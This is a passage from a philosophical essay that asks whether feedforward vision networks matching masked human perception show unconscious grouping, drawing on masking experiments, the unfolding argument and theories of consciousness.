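A likelihood ratio makes the difference clear. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that the network groups as masked people do, and $S$ the hypothesis that it groups as people do when they see the display. The ratio

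$$LR = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid U)}{P(\text{result} \mid S)}$$

is above 1 when a result favours $U$ and below 1 when it favours $S$. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Result for one cue (invented values) | Probability if $U$ | Probability if $S$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network groups by a cue that works masked and seen | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Network fails on a cue that works only when seen | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
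| The same failure, if most networks find the cue hard | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |

If the cues are independent, the ratios multiply. Five shared successes give 0.76, which very slightly favours $S$. Three shared failures give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which would take someone from even odds to being about 98 per cent sure of $U$. But if the three cues are hard for most networks, the failures give only 3.4, which would make the same person about 77 per cent sure.

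Networks seem to fail on some of these cues for reasons unrelated to consciousness, since extra training often removes the failure. The comparison table in the previous section lists only one well-established failure that CNNs share with people shown masked images, and it involves illusory contours. A transformer trained to fill in missing patches drew such contours without recurrent connections.

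A network's successes on cues that fail in people under masking are harder to explain away. With the invented values, each success counts four to one against $U$, whether the cue is easy (0.20 against 0.80) or hard (0.10 against 0.40). ViTs succeed on two such cues, illusory contours and figure-ground assignment. Both successes would be weaker evidence if the experimenter's readout had found information that the network does not use.

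Difficulty may also explain some of the human failures. Ludwig (2023) notes in *The functions of consciousness in visual processing* that masking and suppression weaken the signal inside the visual system, so people may fail a task because the signal is weak and not because they are unaware of the display. He mentions adjusting the display to compensate as one remedy, for example by raising its contrast.

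A defender of the argument could ask experimenters to match the cues for difficulty. If a network failed only on the cues that masking removes, and those cues were no harder to learn than the ones it used successfully, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the failure. This is a reasonable reply, but there is no agreed scale of difficulty that applies to both networks and people.

### Unconscious processing after the first sweep

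The first premise links unconscious grouping to the feedforward sweep, which ends within a fraction of a second. Experiments from Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne suggest that unconscious processing can last much longer.

In the laboratory's sequential metacontrast displays, a vertical line appears at the centre of the screen for about 20 milliseconds. Pairs of lines then appear, one line on each side of the centre and each pair farther out than the last, and people see two streams of lines moving apart. The later lines mask the central one. Yet if the lower half of the central line is shifted slightly to the left, people see a leftward shift in the stream, although all the later lines are straight.

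If a later line in the same stream is offset in the opposite direction, the two offsets cancel, and people can report neither. In a 2019 experiment by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, offsets up to 290 milliseconds apart combined in all observers, and in half of the observers they combined at up to 450 milliseconds. Observers could not separate the offsets even when they knew which lines were offset and tried to see each one.

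Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration*, tested whether this combination depends on grouping by colour. They first adjusted each offset until people named its direction correctly 75 per cent of the time when it appeared alone. They then measured $D$, the percentage of answers that agreed with the central line's offset. If the two offsets combine, we would expect

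$$D_{\text{both}} = D_{\text{central}} + D_{\text{later}} - 50 = 75 + 25 - 50 = 50$$

If people see the offsets separately, $D$ should fall towards 25, because their instructions were to report the last offset they saw.

In one experiment, the line with the later offset was red in a white stream. Thirteen people saw the red line as part of the stream, and for them the offsets combined. Another five saw it as separate from the stream, and for them the offsets combined much less. In a further experiment with 18 other people, the lines alternated between red and white:

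| What people saw | Offsets on lines of the same colour | Offsets on lines of different colours |
|---|---|---|
| One line changing colour smoothly (7 people) | Combined | Combined |
| Two lines, one following the other (6 people) | Combined | Separate |
| One flickering line (5 people) | Separate | Separate |

People could not report the individual offsets, but the offsets combined when people saw the lines as one smoothly moving object. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that signals from areas that represent whole objects may return to the areas that process the offsets. They add that local processing might be enough, and that the results are only correlational. Differences in how people attended to the colour change might have affected both how they saw the stream and how they combined the offsets.

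The groups were also small, and according to the paper's timings, the two offset lines began only 134 or 176 milliseconds apart. The longer window of 450 milliseconds comes from the 2019 work. The central line is also not always invisible. Eight people gave a white one an average visibility of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. However, people consistently fail to report the separate offsets.

Michel and Doerig (2021), in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, use the long window to argue against theories such as Lamme's, which hold that activity within the visual system can be enough for experience. Signals take about 60 milliseconds to reach the cortex and about 15 more to get from V1 to V2, so feedback could begin after about 75. Researchers usually date recurrent processing in visual cortex to 100 to 150 milliseconds. A line that appears after 400 milliseconds cannot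 prevent processing that happened at 150. And when no opposite offset follows, people easily see the first one, so its signal must be strong enough to start recurrent processing. Michel and Doerig conclude that recurrent processing of the first offset happens without the person becoming aware of it.

Lamme could reply that people briefly experience the first offset, but the combined one replaces it before they can report it. Michel and Doerig think this reply would undermine the support his theory gets from masking. Lamme counts a masked display as unseen because he reasons that an attentive person who is ready to respond would report it if she saw it. People in the Lausanne experiments are just as attentive and ready. If they can have experiences they cannot report, so can people who look at masked displays.

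This is a strong objection, but Lamme has another possible reply. *Invisibility and interpretation* points out that people see the first offset on the later lines, not on the central line. Masking might therefore cut off recurrent processing of the central line after the first sweep has passed its offset on. Lamme would still have to explain why, for the next few hundred milliseconds, people do not see that offset on the later lines. Other theories may have trouble too. Michel and Doerig note that workspace theorists usually put the broadcast of information at about 300 milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with a window of more than 400.

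Unseen stimuli do not always combine over such long periods. Ludwig cites a 2014 experiment in which Faivre and Koch used continuous flash suppression to hide dots that flashed one after another, as if a single dot were moving. The unseen motion affected later perception when the flashes were 100 milliseconds apart, but not when they were 400 milliseconds or more apart. In the Lausanne displays, people see the stream and attend to it, which may help the offsets combine over longer periods.

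The argument can still hold given these findings if its first premise covers only sandwich masking, where a later pattern arrives within tens of milliseconds. But then a match would show at most that the network's grouping resembles the grouping that still occurs under masking. It would not show that the network's grouping resembles unconscious grouping in general, because some of that may depend on feedback.

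### How deep is one sweep?

The second premise is true of the wiring, since signals in a 152-layer ResNet pass once from input to output. But the argument also depends on that pass resembling the first sweep through the cortex, which crosses only a few areas.

In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) found that extra network layers can do something the brain probably does through recurrent processing. They pasted objects from 27 categories onto white backgrounds, scenes that fit the object and scenes that did not. People saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then chose the object's name from a list. The 38 people in the analysis did best with white backgrounds and worst with scenes that did not fit, so the background evidently affected how they identified the object.

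Seijdel and colleagues gave the same kinds of picture to seven ResNet networks with 6 to 152 layers. Backgrounds that did not fit the object hurt the shallow networks most. The type of background, and whether there was one, affected the deepest networks much less. According to the researchers, the same is true of people when no mask follows the picture. When they slid a grey patch over each picture, covering the background changed the responses of deeper networks less than those of shallower ones.

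In a second experiment, networks were trained either on whole photographs or on objects already cut out from their backgrounds. Cut-out objects helped the networks with 6 and 10 layers learn faster, but made little difference to those with 18 and 34. The deeper networks apparently learned to separate the object from the background themselves.

If depth has the same effect as recurrent processing, a very deep feedforward network may be a better model of people viewing unmasked pictures than of people viewing masked ones. But the evidence that the two are interchangeable is limited. Seijdel and colleagues found the same improvement from a feedforward to a recurrent network as from 6 to 18 ResNet layers, but the recurrent network was also deeper than the feedforward one and had a different number of parameters. The networks were also shown larger objects, always in the centre, whereas people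 saw small objects in any of nine places.

A defender could restrict the argument to shallow networks or to a deep network's early layers. This would remove some of the mismatches, since the early layers of ViTs were close to chance on figure and ground in artificial displays. But it would not remove them all, because AlexNet has only eight layers and still detected long contours after training.

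### Turning a loop into layers

There is a more general problem with using the wiring as evidence. Suppose three units respond to three aligned segments, of which the middle one is faint, so that the inputs are 1, 0.4 and 1. In a recurrent network, each unit adds to its input 0.3 times the activity of its neighbours at the previous step:

$$h_i^{(t)} = x_i + 0.3\left(h_{i-1}^{(t-1)} + h_{i+1}^{(t-1)}\right)$$

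All activity starts at zero, and each end unit has only one neighbour. After the first step, the activities equal the inputs. After the second, the middle unit's activity is 0.4 + 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 1, and each end unit's is 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.12. The signals between neighbours have raised the activity for the faint segment until it almost matches the others.

Six units in two layers can do the same calculation without a loop. The three in the first layer copy the inputs. Each of the three in the second layer receives its own input from the image again, plus 0.3 times the activity of the neighbouring units in the first layer. The result is 1.12, 1 and 1.12, as before, but no signal returns to a unit that helped produce it. A third step would need three more units. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that if each layer can have its own weights, the stack can do everything the loop did and more.

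Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn this equivalence against theories that identify consciousness with a pattern of connections. They start from four premises:

- Research on consciousness relies on physical measurements that go back to people's reports.
- For every recurrent system there is a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
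- If two systems always give the same outputs, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring what happens inside them.
- Researchers cannot decide in advance which internal activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they want to find out.

If surgeons replaced the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that gave the same outputs, she would still say that the rain sounds like music, and she would give the same answers in every experiment. If recurrent processing theory allows that she would still hear consciously, recurrence is not necessary for consciousness. If it implies that she would not, no experiment could support that claim. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

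One can resist the fourth premise, because researchers might first establish in healthy people which brain activity goes with experience, and then use that activity as evidence when reports are unreliable or missing. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes Larissa Albantakis's related objection that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, but nothing comparable supports the replacement system's reports.

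Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if experience can change while everything measurable stays the same, it has no effect on what people report. There would then be no reason to trust the reports on which these theories rely. That seems a serious problem for anyone who accepts the second half of the dilemma, but less so for someone who rejects the fourth premise and treats brain measurements as evidence.

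If Doerig and colleagues are right, the fact that a network is feedforward does not show that its grouping is unconscious. A two-layer stack might be a feedforward version of the recurrent processing that accompanies conscious seeing.

### Unconscious compared with what?

In the experiments on masked dots, "unconscious" marked a contrast within one person. The experimenter compared her responses to displays she rated 0 with her responses to displays she rated 3. A network that names objects gives no such ratings, and it may never consciously see anything. If it never does, all of its grouping is unconscious, including any that perfectly matches the grouping of attentive people, and the argument's conclusion is true however closely the network matches people.

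The best reply is to define "the unconscious kind" by its mechanism, as the processing by which people group elements they do not see. Researchers could then establish that a network shares that mechanism without deciding whether it has experiences. This makes the conclusion meaningful but limits it to how the network groups elements, leaving open whether it sees them.

Some philosophers doubt that masked displays produce unconscious perception, even in people. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016), Ian Phillips and Ned Block disagree about what the experiments establish. Phillips considers the idea that perception must represent the outside world and must belong to the person, not just to part of her visual system. One sign that a representation belongs to the person is that she can use it to guide what she does as a whole person.

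His main example is a 2014 experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge, in which people named the colour of a patch that followed an unseen one. They were about 25 milliseconds faster when the two surfaces had the same colour, even though a change in lighting altered the light reaching the eye. Phillips grants that the visual system probably represented the colour of the unseen surface. But he thinks the first patch may have made it easier for the visual system to process the second without making anything available to the person.

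The same account could explain why unseen columns of dots speed up responses to visible columns. It fits less well with the recordings in which an unseen prime made people start preparing to respond with the wrong hand, because that effect had spread beyond the visual system. Still, starting a key press involuntarily hardly counts as the person using the information.

Ned Block, by contrast, regards seeing as a single kind of process with conscious and unconscious forms. His favourite evidence is continuous flash suppression, under which people perform at chance and often insist, for seconds at a time, that they see only the flashing patterns. He cites experiments in which fearful faces and odd scenes break through the suppression sooner than ordinary ones. Phillips answers that people may just find some images easier to detect, an objection that also applies to the breakthrough times of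 Kanizsa triangles. Block concedes that no one can prove that a state is unconscious, but adds that no one can prove that a state is conscious either.

If Phillips is right, masked grouping may be processing inside the visual system that does not amount to perception by the person. The argument could still hold if it referred to such processing instead of "unconscious perception", since priming shows that something related the dots to each other. But his test is difficult to apply to a network. If a grouping changes the scores for the object categories, it affects the only thing the network does. If an experimenter's classifier can find the grouping but the scores do not depend on it, the network does not use it. Neither case is much like a person who can act on what she perceives.

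### Networks that do more than masked people

If matching the masking list showed that a network's grouping is unconscious, then producing a grouping that isn't on the list should show that the network sees consciously. Illusory contours seem to disappear under masking in people, but a masked autoencoder draws edges between Kanizsa discs, so by the same reasoning it should count as consciously seeing those edges.

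Few people would accept that. The obvious reply is that the network cannot see, however well it groups, because it has no recurrent connections. If so, the wiring alone determines whether it sees, and the match with masked people adds nothing. The match can count as evidence of unconscious grouping only if a mismatch would count as evidence against it.

Ludwig's account of what consciousness adds to vision comes closest to supporting the inference from abilities to seeing. He compares what people can do with seen and unseen displays, and tentatively concludes that with consciousness they can extract meaning from more complex images, represent space and time more precisely, and combine information over larger distances and longer periods. As an example of the last, he cites experiments by Harris and colleagues in which a local brightness illusion survived suppression but the Kanizsa triangle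 did not.

Ludwig hopes such functions can eventually serve as markers of consciousness. If a function never occurs unconsciously, its presence would be enough to ascribe consciousness to a system. But he expects the functions of consciousness to differ between individuals, species and tasks, so a limit found in people need not apply to other systems. For example, combining information over large distances may be difficult for unconscious human vision but trivial for a ViT, which can do it in its first layer.

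The limit on unconscious grouping is not clear-cut even in people. Ludwig describes patients with neglect who deny seeing half the elements of a Kanizsa-style figure but still experience the illusion. Their brains presumably combine the unseen elements with the seen ones, which suggests that it matters whether all the elements are unseen or only some.

### What the theories imply

The main theories of consciousness have different requirements, and only some of them depend on the wiring:

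| Theory | What it requires for consciousness | Verdict on a feedforward network that groups elements |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, read physically | Parts that physically affect each other in loops | Unconscious |
| Recurrent processing, read as an algorithm | A computation that repeatedly revises its own results | Depends on whether the layers carry out such a computation |
| Global workspace | Information that is available to many other processes | Depends on whether the network makes the grouping available in this way |
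| Higher-order | A representation of the system's own perceptual state | Unconscious unless the network has such a representation |
| Integrated information | Physical parts that affect each other as an integrated whole | Unconscious |

Under most of these theories, the cues a network uses make no difference to whether it is conscious. Integrated information theory's measure, $\phi$, is zero for every feedforward system, so the theory implies that a feedforward network would be unconscious even if it grouped exactly as attentive people do. Higher-order theories require a conscious system to monitor its own perceptual states, which grouping dots into columns does not involve.

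A feedforward network could in principle have a global workspace. Doerig and colleagues sketch one in which each layer copies the workspace's contents to the next, so other processes can use them at any stage. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) cites work on language models that found something similar, a small set of representations that many later computations use within a single pass. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a workspace. Finding that a vision network groups elements would not show that it makes the result widely available, so that would need the same kind of test.

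The list of cues matters most for recurrent processing theory. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme argues that perceptual organisation is central to the change from unconscious to conscious vision. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which reports on a project for assessing AI systems, describes a version of the theory that also ties consciousness to organised perception, but adds a requirement for something that works like the feedback loops in human vision. A ViT that separates figure from ground and groups whole objects has much of this organisation. Whether it has anything that works like the feedback loops depends on how one reads that requirement.

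In reports from 2023 and 2025, Patrick Butlin and colleagues look for "indicator properties", features of AI systems, such as recurrence, that would count as evidence of consciousness if particular theories are true. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they adopt the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness because it gives researchers something to check in an AI system. *On the utility of toy models* explains that recurrent processing theory fits this approach only if it requires a recurrent algorithm and not a particular physical arrangement.

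On that reading, a stack of layers that repeats the same operation on its own results might qualify, even though its signals only go forward. A stack in which every layer does something different would be a weaker candidate. Evidence that a network groups elements step by step, as people do when they trace a curve, would then be relevant to whether it sees. A list of the cues it handles would be less useful, because it would not include how the network handles them.

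Chandaria and colleagues explain the physical reading. In the brain, neurons in higher and lower visual areas affect each other at the same time. The transistors that run a transformer do not, because the chip moves data between memory and processor on a fixed schedule. The same is presumably true of a recurrent network running on an ordinary chip. If the physical reading is right, adding feedback connections to the program would not make the network any more likely to see, even if it grouped elements exactly as attentive people do.
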